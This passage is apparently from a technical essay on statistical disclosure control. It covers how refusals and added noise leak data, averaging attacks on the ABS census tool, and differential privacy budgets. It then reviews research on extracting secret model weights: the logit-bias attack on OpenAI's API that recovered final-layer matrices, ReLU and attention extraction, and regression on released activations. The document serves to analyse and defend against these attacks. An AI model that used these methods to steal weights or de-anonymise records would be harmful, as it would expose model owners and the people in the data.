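A refusal can disclose the data it is meant to protect. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three values and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest value, and the server refuses. If the largest value were 7, the server could safely answer, because the other two could be 4 and 4, or 2 and 6. The answer would reveal all three values only if the largest were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The user can therefore conclude from the refusal that each value is 5.

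In another example from the slides, the server does not account for what its own refusals reveal. All values lie between 0 and 100, and the server refuses any answer that would narrow someone's value to a range of width 1. It refuses to give $d_1 + d_2$, so both values must be between 0 and 1, or both between 99 and 100. It then gives $d_2 + d_3$ as 50, because that answer by itself only narrows $d_2$ to between 0 and 50. Combined with the earlier refusal, the answer rules out the higher range, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are at most 1, and $d_3$ is at least 49.

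In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy they called simulatable auditing. The server decides whether to answer using only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. The user has the same information and could do the same calculation, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the first example, the user can't rule out that all three values are 5, so the server would refuse to give the largest value whatever the data were. This is safe, but it withholds an answer that would almost always be harmless.

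The waste is worse with yes-or-no data. As Shmatikov points out, any count could turn out to equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it had said yes. A simulatable server that refused every query with this risk could never release a count.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a server that calculates everything each refusal reveals and accounts for it when judging later queries. In the example with ranges, this server would not have answered the second query. However, each decision requires solving optimisation problems, and *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes checking every query automatically as practically infeasible.

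### The same noise for the same people

Adding noise lets a custodian answer more queries, but if the noise is new each time, a user can repeat a query and average out the noise. Storing each answer and giving the same answer again does not solve the problem. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* explains, users can phrase one question in many ways, and in a rich enough query language no program can always tell whether two questions are equivalent.

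The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) avoids this by basing the noise on the records a query selects instead of the query's wording. Its TableBuilder tool, launched in 2009, lets users design their own tables of census counts. *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables* (Marley and Leaver, 2011) explains that every record has a permanent random number. The program combines the numbers of the people in a cell into a cell key, then uses the key and the true count to look up an adjustment in a fixed table. Two queries that select the same people therefore get the same adjustment, even if they are worded differently.

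Groups that differ by one person usually get different adjustments. If the true counts are 24 and 23, the tool might publish 25 and 21, and the difference of 4 would reveal little about the extra person. The method needs no log of past queries, and users who collude gain nothing by asking the same question twice. But the random numbers must never change. The Office for National Statistics' *Cell Key Perturbation in Python*, a British tool for the same method, warns that changing them would make the results inconsistent.

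*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes a leak that consistency itself creates. Suppose someone knows that 23 of the 24 people in a group are married and wants to know whether the last one is. They request the size of the group and the number of married members. If the last person is married, both queries select the same people, so the answers must be identical. Different answers therefore reveal that the last person is not married.

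That attack needs a lot of outside knowledge, but Asghar and Kaafar found another that needs none. In a region of 12 suburbs with a true population of $n$, the attacker divides the suburbs into two sets, requests the population of each and adds the answers, which gives $n$ plus two random errors. Dividing the suburbs differently produces two new groups of people, so the errors change but the true sum is still $n$. There are 2,047 ways to divide 12 suburbs, so the attacker can average the results until the errors almost vanish.

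If each error is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 200 divisions, which takes 400 queries, reduces this to $2/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.14. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number then gives the true population more than 99.9% of the time. The attacker can find the population of a thirteenth suburb by calculating the total with and without it and subtracting. This works even if the tool hides very small counts and so shows the thirteenth suburb as empty.

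For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar did not attack the real census tool. They ran the ABS algorithm on artificial data instead, adding errors of up to 2 and hiding counts below 5. For a variable with 107 categories, they recovered all 107 counts exactly with 400 queries per category, including six that had been hidden, and 104 with 100 queries per category. They also tried larger errors, of up to 5, on an extract from the US census, and recovered about 93% of the counts with 500 queries for each age.

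Keeping the maximum error secret would not have helped much. If an attacker adds the published numbers of men and women in a group and subtracts the published total, the true counts cancel, leaving only the errors. Repeating this for many groups shows how large the errors can get.

Both attacks depend on the tool adding separate noise to totals. The Australian Bureau of Statistics explains in *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021) that it does this for accuracy, because summing many adjusted cells would also sum their errors. Asghar and Kaafar conclude that the noise must grow with the square root of the number of queries to withstand averaging, much as Dinur and Nissim's theorem would suggest. Noise of a fixed size can therefore protect only a limited number of answers.

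When told of the attack, the ABS said it planned to cap the number of queries per user, restrict unregistered users to highly aggregated data and monitor the logs. A cap would have to be strict, since 100 queries per category removed nearly all the noise. Monitoring is difficult because an attacker can scatter the queries among ordinary ones or divide the suburbs into three sets instead of two.

Consistent noise is more useful against the accidental disclosures that worry research facilities. Chien (2022), in *ABS DataLab output checking tools*, warns of differencing between the outputs of different projects. If two projects' counts carried consistent noise, subtracting one from the other would usually reveal little, even if no checker had compared them.

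### Noise in regressions

Regressions need a different method. The least-squares equations from earlier can be written as $X^\top(y - X\beta) = 0$. A server can replace the zero with a list $u$ of small random numbers and solve

$$X^\top(y - X\beta) = u.$$

The Australian server that Rai and Hall studied also added noise at this stage. In the earlier example, adding the record (4, 10) changed $X^\top y$ by (10, 40), which revealed the outcome of 10. With noise, a reader who subtracts the first run from the second gets (10, 40) minus the change in $u$. If the first entry of $u$ is 6 higher in the second run, the reader calculates an outcome of 4 instead of 10. Noise about as large as one record's contribution can therefore hide that record, and it would barely change the coefficients in a regression on thousands of records.

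The sums of $y$ and $xy$ appear in the equations for every regression of $y$ on $x$, whatever other variables the researcher adds. Someone who knows the explanatory variables could therefore also average away the noise in those two sums by requesting many regressions with different extra variables, unless the server used the same noise for the sums every time.

*Confidentialising Survival Analysis Output in a Remote Data Access System* (O'Keefe, Sparks and colleagues, 2012) combines several protections for regressions on survival times. The server analyses a random 95% of the records and keeps the same sample for all similar queries from one analyst. It also limits the influence of unusual records, rounds the coefficients and withholds the standard errors. The fixed sample stops an analyst from averaging over many samples, but it includes the same people every time, so sampling alone would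 do little against differencing. Rounding the coefficients and withholding the standard errors probably matter more.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which researchers developed in response to Dinur and Nissim's theorem, limits how much any one record can affect what a custodian releases. Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Let $M$ be a procedure that uses random numbers to turn a dataset into a result. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record and every set $O$ of possible results,

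$$\Pr[M(x) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in O] + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one person's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely, because $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. A positive $\delta$, usually tiny, allows that limit to fail in rare cases.

To release a count in this way, a custodian can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of about 14 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This noise is enough to obscure anyone's contribution, because one person can change a count by at most 1. A total of incomes needs far more noise, because one very rich person can change it a lot.

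Suppose an outsider knows every record except one and thinks there is an even chance that the remaining person has a certain disease. After a release with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the outsider's estimate can rise to at most 52.5%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can rise to 73%. No later calculation on the result, such as subtracting releases or feeding them into a linear program, can get the outsider past the limit.

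Differential privacy hides single records but reveals what the records have in common, so people can still draw general conclusions. If a study finds that smoking causes a disease, readers learn something about every smoker, including those who took no part. This makes differential privacy an awkward fit for protecting model weights.

### Adding up the losses

Under basic composition, the $\varepsilon$ values of differentially private releases from one dataset add up, and so do their $\delta$ values. The custodian can set a total in advance and stop when the sum reaches it. One hundred releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 10$. That is a weak guarantee, because it allows an attacker's odds that a person is in the dataset to rise by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which could turn an even chance into near certainty.

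Simple addition assumes that every release is as revealing as possible about the same person. In practice the noise sometimes points towards the truth and sometimes away from it, so the losses partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem makes use of this. If each of $k$ releases is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, then for any $\delta > 0$ all of them together are $(\varepsilon', \delta)$-differentially private, where

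$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

For 100 releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 6.3.

| Releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Simple addition | Advanced composition, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

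With these settings, the theorem gives a smaller total than simple addition only from 35 releases onwards. The custodian can use whichever total is smaller. A total of 6.3 would still allow a probability of 50% to rise to 99.8%, although this is an upper limit that an attacker may not be able to approach.

A custodian who wants a strong guarantee has to accept less accurate results. Suppose 30 papers need 3,000 overlapping counts from the register of 300 people with a rare disease. If the total is to stay at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, advanced composition allows an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0034 per count. Each count then needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 420, more than the number of people on the register. In a database of 20 million patients, the same noise would typically change a count of 100,000 by less than half a percent. Other kinds of noise give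 somewhat more accurate counts, but the noise still has to grow with the square root of the number of counts.

A privacy budget also runs out, so one project's releases leave less for the next, as they do on Gomatam and colleagues' dynamic server. But if the custodian sets how much of the budget each release uses without looking at the data, a refusal reveals nothing about them, because it depends only on how much of the budget is left.

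### Why research facilities seldom set a budget

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *DataLab Safe Researcher Training* (2026) lists the standard rules for outputs from its research environment. They resemble the British rules and do not include a privacy budget.

One difficulty is planning how to divide a privacy budget. The US Census Bureau could do this for the 2020 census because it decided in advance which tables to publish. A research facility does not know what researchers will request in ten years' time. If it saves most of the budget for them, today's results will be noisier than they need to be, and if it uses the budget freely, it may have to close the dataset.

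Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also hard. Zhu and Castro Fernandez point out that $\varepsilon$ describes the worst case over all possible datasets, so a custodian learns little from it about the people in the real dataset. They propose showing the custodian how the risk from a release varies between those people. In a study with 56 participants, those who saw this information chose $\varepsilon$ more consistently.

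They also suggest that the custodian decide query by query whether to answer, without having to set a total budget, and track the cumulative privacy loss with a tool called a privacy odometer. Because these decisions depend on the data, the chosen $\varepsilon$ can leak information, much as a refusal can. Zhu and Castro Fernandez therefore designed a version that also protects the choice of $\varepsilon$ with differential privacy.

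A budget would also change how researchers work. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result, so a checker cannot establish it by looking at a finished table. Someone has to work out how much one record could change the result and add noise to match, which is easy for a count but difficult for arbitrary code. Researchers who can see the exact records may also use them to decide which results to report, and the noise in those results does not mask anything that choice reveals about the records.

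Most facilities have already released many exact results. An exact count has no finite $\varepsilon$, because changing one record can make a possible result impossible. A facility that adopted a budget now could limit the privacy loss added by future releases, but not the total loss from all its releases combined.

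## Recovering weights from a model's final outputs

When a model's weights are secret, its final output is the least revealing thing a job can release, and customers of a closed model also see it. For a language model, this output may be text, the probabilities of the possible next tokens, or the logits from which those probabilities are computed. Researchers have used such outputs to recover one layer of commercial models and, under more artificial conditions, nearly all the weights of much smaller networks.

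### The last layer of a language model

A language model turns its last activation, a vector $g$ of $h$ numbers, into logits by multiplying it by a matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg.$$

The model's hidden width, $h$, is much smaller than its vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this redundancy to recover $W$ in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

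Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden width of 2 and the last matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A prompt that produces the activation (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3), and one that produces (1, 4) gives (1, 4, 5). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so every response lies in the same plane. An outsider who collects enough responses will notice this and conclude that the width is 2. Placing the two responses side by side gives

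$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The outsider now has $W$ multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, whose columns are the two hidden activations. More logits cannot remove this ambiguity, but a job that also released the activations would.

In a real model, rounding pushes the responses slightly off the plane. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of responses into independent directions and measures how much the responses vary along each. For Pythia 1.4B, the variation drops sharply after about 2,048 directions, which is the model's width. They tested six open models, and for five of them their estimate of the width was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model's activations use only 757 dimensions. To check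 the recovered matrices, they aligned each with the true one using the best-fitting invertible matrix. The remaining errors were between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

Commercial interfaces did not show all the logits. OpenAI's showed the logarithms of the five highest probabilities, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token $R$ that was already the most likely. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the reported log-probabilities, then

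$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every logit relative to $R$. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the matrix | Error in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
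| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues suggest is to forbid queries that use both biases and log-probabilities, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. But an attacker with only the biases can still recover the logits by adjusting the biases until the most likely token changes, which takes about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25.

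A research job might return all the logits, which would make these tricks unnecessary. For LLaMA 7B, slightly more than 4,096 responses would be enough. They would contain about 131 million numbers, roughly as many as the last layer's matrix. That matrix holds about 2% of the model's weights, and the corresponding matrix in LLaMA 65B holds only 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear.

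### Bends in a ReLU network

Research on recovering the deeper layers has mostly used small networks that accept any list of numbers as input. If such a network uses ReLUs, its output is piecewise linear, and the points where its slope changes reveal individual neurons.

Take the layer of two neurons from the beginning, and suppose that the network's output is the first activation plus twice the second:

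$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 6).$$

At the input (3, 2), only the first neuron is on, and the slope of $f$ is $(2, -1)$. An attacker can measure this slope by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. When $x_1 + x_2$ passes 6, the second neuron switches on and the slope becomes $(4, 1)$. The change is $(2, 2)$, a multiple of the second neuron's weights, $(1, 1)$. The slope changes where the second neuron's value is zero, so the position of the change gives that neuron's bias, $-6$.

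Attackers cannot tell from the bend which side the neuron is active on. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - t$, a neuron that switches off at the bend changes the slope in the same way as one that switches on. They therefore first recover each neuron's weights up to a constant factor and work out the sign separately. They then calculate the first layer's outputs and use them as the known inputs to the second layer, and so on.

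Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can no longer choose a layer's inputs freely. A bend also reveals only the weights from neurons that are on at that point, so the attacker has to combine several bends to get a complete row. Earlier attacks barely got past the third layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found two reasons: the attacks often had too few independent equations, and they sometimes mistook a bend from a deeper layer for one from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues addressed both problems and extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, one that classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and one that classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

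Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output of the CIFAR-10 network and 99.7% of those in the MNIST network. These figures overstate the attack's success, because the first layer is the easiest to recover and holds about 98% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights. From the fifth hidden layer on, the attack recovered between 85% and 95% of these weights in each layer. They therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs for which no relevant weight is missing. Coverage was 73% for the CIFAR-10 network and 75% for the MNIST network. For roughly that share of inputs, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's.

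More queries would recover some of the missing weights but not others. To learn the weight that connects an earlier neuron to a later one, the attacker needs a bend of the later neuron at a point where the earlier one is on. If the earlier neuron is off at every bend of the later one, the attacker can't recover the weight, even if it affects the network's output on other inputs. A single weight of this kind in the MNIST network's seventh layer affected 11% of inputs. In a separate test on the same network, doubling the number of bends reduced the number of missing weights that more queries could recover from 11 to 5, but the eight unreachable weights were still missing.

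The attack also took more than 900 million queries to extract the CIFAR-10 network, which has only about 25,000 weights. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, it stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered 12 of the 16 neurons too imprecisely to continue. Liu and colleagues say rounding errors were the main obstacle, even though their target networks calculated with 64 bits per number, far more than commercial models normally use.

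### Recovering weights from labels alone

Some networks return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". An attacker can still find inputs where the label changes and follow the boundary between the two labels. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches on or off, where it usually bends.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used these bends to extract trained networks from labels alone. Their main contribution is a way to work out the neurons' signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this step got 506 of 510 signs right. The complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. It recovered every neuron except those that are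 never or almost never on.

The copies gave the same label as the originals for more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, so the figure does not measure how often the copies would agree on real pictures. When Biswas and colleagues tried to rebuild two CIFAR-10 classifiers, their copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time, even though their method also used gradients and hidden activations.

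Labels also leave more ambiguity than logits. Doubling all the logits, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which one is highest, so an attacker cannot learn their scale or common level from labels alone. As Biswas and colleagues point out, one label from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. A job that returned only labels would therefore release information slowly, but the information could still add up over many labels.

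### Attention

Language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part resembles the networks above, but recovering the weights of the attention part requires different methods.

In a simple version of attention, the input is a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and $q$ is the last of them. An attention head gives each position $i$ the score $x_i^\top W q$. It exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum to get the attention weights. The output is the average of the numbers $x_i^\top v$, weighted by the attention weights. The secret consists of the $d \times d$ matrix $W$ and the vector $v$.

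Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, show that an attacker who can choose the vectors can recover both with about $d^2$ queries. If the sequence has only one vector, $x$, all the attention is on it, so the output is $x^\top v$. With $d$ such queries, the attacker learns $v$. Next the attacker submits pairs of vectors, $q + u$ followed by $q$. If the first receives the attention weight $\alpha$, the output is

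$$y = q^\top v + \alpha\, u^\top v, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = u^\top W q.$$

Suppose $q^\top v = 1$, $u^\top v = 2$ and the output is 2.5. Then $\alpha$ is 0.75, and $u^\top W q$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. This is a linear equation in $W$, and $d^2$ suitable choices of $u$ and $q$ determine the whole matrix. The attack uses $d^2 + d$ queries, one for each secret number. If $W$ has a low rank $r$, as it usually does in practice, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to $rd$.

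A real attention layer has several heads and adds their outputs together. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the heads' parameters are then not always identifiable. Two heads with the same $W$, for example, behave exactly like one head whose $v$ is the sum of theirs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. They submit the vector $q + u$ followed by $m$ copies of $q$. As $m$ grows, the attention on the first vector falls, at a rate that depends on the head. After subtracting the output for $q$ alone, the attacker is left with

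$$R(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h},$$

where $r_h$ depends on the head's $W$ and $c_h$ on its $v$. The values of $R$ for $m$ from 1 to $2H$ are enough to separate the $H$ heads, and extra queries show which results belong to the same head. The total is $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries. With eight heads and vectors of 128 numbers, that comes to 524,273 queries for 132,096 parameters, or about four per parameter.

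This method is very sensitive to rounding. It succeeded in every test when the outputs had 180 digits. Ordinary 64-bit outputs have about 16 digits. With those outputs and vectors of only three numbers, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with two heads, 1 of 100 with four heads, and none with eight.

### A complete transformer block

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) give strong evidence that the rounding in real models does not protect their weights, despite what that result might suggest. They recovered complete blocks with up to 1,049,088 parameters, even when the target calculated with only 16 bits per number. The blocks include attention, a feed-forward part, normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, and residual connections, which add each part's input to its output. The attacker chooses a sequence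 of input vectors and sees only the output vector for the last position.

Outputs cannot determine all the weights stored in such a block. Each head's scores depend only on the product of two matrices, called the query and key matrices. If both were single numbers, 6 and 2 would produce the same scores as 3 and 4. More generally, multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the scores unchanged. The same is true of the two matrices that determine what a head adds to the output, and the scale factors in the normalisation steps can be absorbed into neighbouring matrices. Changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same are called the block's symmetries, and they include swapping two neurons, as in the small layer at the beginning.

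Zheng and colleagues therefore try to recover the effective parameters, which are the combinations of weights that affect the output. These are one score matrix and one value matrix for each attention head, and the feed-forward weights, up to symmetries that leave the output unchanged.

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker chooses sequences for which the attention weights do not depend on the secret scores. For example, a sequence of one vector always receives all the attention. The heads then act together as a single matrix, the sum of their value matrices, and the attacker estimates it.
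2. With this matrix, the attacker can calculate what enters the feed-forward part for any one-vector query, and what comes out of it. The attacker fits a wider network to these pairs and uses it to find the weights of a network with the correct width.
3. The attacker submits longer sequences and uses the recovered feed-forward part to work backwards from the block's output to the output of the attention part. Further calculations separate the heads and give their score and value matrices.
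4. The attacker adjusts all the recovered parameters together until the copy reproduces the outputs of the whole block as closely as possible.

For the largest blocks, this took between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. Less than one query per parameter was enough because each query returned a vector of 256 numbers, which gave the attacker about 65 to 120 numbers per parameter. The smallest blocks needed more than five queries per parameter, but each query returned only 16 numbers, so the attacker received roughly as much data per parameter as with the largest blocks.

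The next table gives the relative errors for the largest block with a ReLU feed-forward part, which has 788,224 parameters. FP64, FP32 and FP16 are number formats with 64, 32 and 16 bits. BF16 also has 16 bits, but it has a wider range and fewer digits of precision than FP16.

| Target's number format | Error in the block's output | Error in the worst attention head | Error in the worst feed-forward neuron |
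|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| FP32 | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| FP16 | 0.08% | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| BF16 | 0.66% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

The output error for the million-parameter block, which has the gated feed-forward part common in current language models, was at most 0.82% in BF16. Rounding a single number in that format can change it by up to 0.4%, so the copies were nearly as accurate as the format allows. Low precision makes the recovered weights less accurate, hence the 3.1% error, but the copies still behave almost exactly like the original.

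Zheng and colleagues avoid much of the trouble with rounding by fitting the parameters to many outputs from widely spaced inputs, rather than relying on tiny differences between outputs. The rounding errors then partly cancel. They also see a whole vector after each query, whereas Kim and Kim's attacker sees one number.

### How far this is from a real model

All 72 of Zheng and colleagues' test runs succeeded, but the researchers drew the blocks' weights at random. Training can produce neurons that are almost always on or off, which made some weights in Liu and colleagues' networks hard to recover. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and every dimension of the block and can query it in isolation.

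In November 2026, Lin and colleagues published a method for transformers with several layers, not just one block. According to Zheng and colleagues, it recovered small synthetic models but needed 128-bit arithmetic and the output vectors for every position.

Zheng and colleagues' blocks also have no positional encoding, which gives a model each token's position in the text. This may not be a major limitation, because rotary encodings, a common type, would mainly complicate the third stage of the attack. They work by changing the attention scores, and the first two stages use only inputs for which the secret scores have no effect. Lin and colleagues' method already handles rotary encodings when the attacker knows how they work.

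The attacks assume that the attacker can submit any vector, and this assumption protects ordinary language models more than any of the others, because their customers cannot do so. A customer who types text can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which enters the model as a fixed vector. The attacks on attention and on the full block depend on inputs that this customer cannot submit, such as a vector of zeros, a vector with its sign reversed, or a vector moved slightly in a chosen direction. A research job may have no such restriction. Interpretability researchers often write their own activations into a layer to see how the model's behaviour changes, and a job that can do this can choose the layer's input as freely as Zheng and colleagues' attacker. If the job can also read that block's output, it no longer has to deal with the layers above.

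## Recovering weights from released activations

Attacks on final outputs are difficult because the attacker has to work out what happened inside the network. But if a job releases a layer's inputs and outputs, the attacker can find that layer's weights by ordinary linear regression.

### A layer as a regression

Take the small layer from the beginning, whose matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1) and whose biases are 1 and −6. Suppose that a job releases its inputs and outputs at three positions in a text:

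| Input | Output before the ReLU | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (5, −1) | (5, 0) |
| (4, 2) | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

Assume first that the outsider sees the outputs before the ReLU. From the first position to the second, the first input rises by 1 and the outputs rise by 2 and 1, so the first column of $W$ is (2, 1). From the first position to the third, the second input rises by 2 and the outputs change by −2 and 2, so the second column is (−1, 1). Multiplying $W$ by the input (3, 2) gives (4, 5). The actual output was (5, −1), so the biases are 1 and −6.

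With more positions, least squares also recovers the weights. The inputs are the explanatory variables, each output is an outcome, and the coefficients for that output are one row of $W$ and its bias. Because a layer's inputs completely determine its outputs, there are no residuals apart from rounding, and the coefficients are the weights. A regression on people does leave residuals, because no list of characteristics fully determines someone's income.

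If the job releases only the values after the ReLU, the outsider can still solve for the first neuron's weights, because that neuron is on at all three positions. The second neuron is on at only one position, which gives one equation for three unknowns, so the outsider needs more positions where it is on. A neuron that is on at one position in 50 takes about 50 times as much text as one that is always on, and the weights of a neuron that is never on stay unknown.

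### A layer of realistic size

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,097 unknown weights and biases, or about 16.8 million. Each position gives 4,096 equations, one per output, so 4,097 independent positions are enough to solve for them. That is roughly 3,000 words of English. The exported file would hold about 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the layer has weights, and take up 67 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

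Real language models need a few adjustments. The feed-forward part usually widens the vector before narrowing it again. If the middle is 16,384 wide, finding the second matrix takes about 16,385 positions, because each output depends on that many unknowns. Many current models also use gated neurons, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write as

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i,$$

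where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two different weighted sums of the same input and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. If a job releases all the $g_i$ and $u_i$, each set gives an ordinary regression. If it releases only the products $a_i$, the equations for the first two matrices are no longer linear, but the matrix that reads the $a_i$ is as exposed as before. In the attention part, the query, key and value vectors are all linear functions of the same input, so releasing them exposes their matrices too.

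### How many inputs determine a whole network

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* how many inputs are enough to identify a network. Their first theorem applies when an outsider sees only the final outputs and the network's activation functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Examples include tanh, the sigmoid, the sine and SiLU, which is common in language models. If the network has $q$ weights, then for almost any choice of $2q + 1$ inputs, any two sets of weights that give the same outputs on those inputs compute the same function everywhere. The 2 appears because the proof compares two sets of $q$ weights. The theorem does not provide a way to find the weights.

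The second theorem covers an outsider who also sees every hidden activation. The number of inputs then only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. For almost every choice of inputs and almost every network, the activations determine the weights exactly, rather than only up to the usual symmetries. The activation function must be analytic, non-polynomial and one-to-one. The proof uses the regression above, inverting the activation function and then solving for each layer separately. The same inputs work for every layer, so the number needed does not grow with depth.

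For ten square layers of width 4,096, which have about 168 million weights, the first theorem guarantees that about 336 million inputs are enough, and the second guarantees that 4,097 are enough. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of hidden activations, because an attacker may need far fewer final outputs than the first theorem's figure. Zheng and colleagues, for example, needed less than half a query per parameter for their largest blocks. However, Sarangi and colleagues show that neither bound can be lowered much in general. For some sine networks with a single output number, whole regions of possible choices of $2q - 2$ inputs fail, and for some tanh networks, one input per neuron in the widest layer is not enough.

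The one-to-one condition excludes the sine and SiLU. SiLU dips slightly below zero and rises again, so two different inputs can produce the same small negative value. This ambiguity offers little protection in practice, because each positive value of SiLU comes from only one input, and an outsider can run the regression on those values alone. Sarangi and colleagues also prove a version for layered analytic networks that does not need the condition, but it requires $q + q_{\max} + 1$ inputs, where $q_{\max}$ is the number of weights in the largest layer. For the ten layers, that is about 185 million inputs.

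For ReLU networks, no finite number of final outputs is enough. Three ReLU neurons can form a small triangular bump:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c + \varepsilon) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - c - \varepsilon).$$

This function has height $\varepsilon$ at $c$ and is zero at any distance of $\varepsilon$ or more. Suppose that an outsider tests the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Two networks with $c = 0.55$, the first with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the second with $\varepsilon = 0.04$, both return zero every time, yet they differ at 0.55. Any finite set of inputs leaves gaps that could contain a bump like this. Analytic functions don't have this problem, because their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Hidden activations would distinguish the two networks, since at the input 0.6 the first neuron has the value 0.06 in the first network and 0.09 in the second,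 but they would not help with a neuron that outputs zero at every tested input.

Sarangi and colleagues therefore prove an approximate result for ReLU networks. If the inputs come at random from some distribution, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, any network of the same architecture that matches the target on all of them also matches it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. With hidden activations, a sufficient number of inputs is

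$$\frac{6}{\varepsilon}\left(q \ln\frac{24e\,\ell}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

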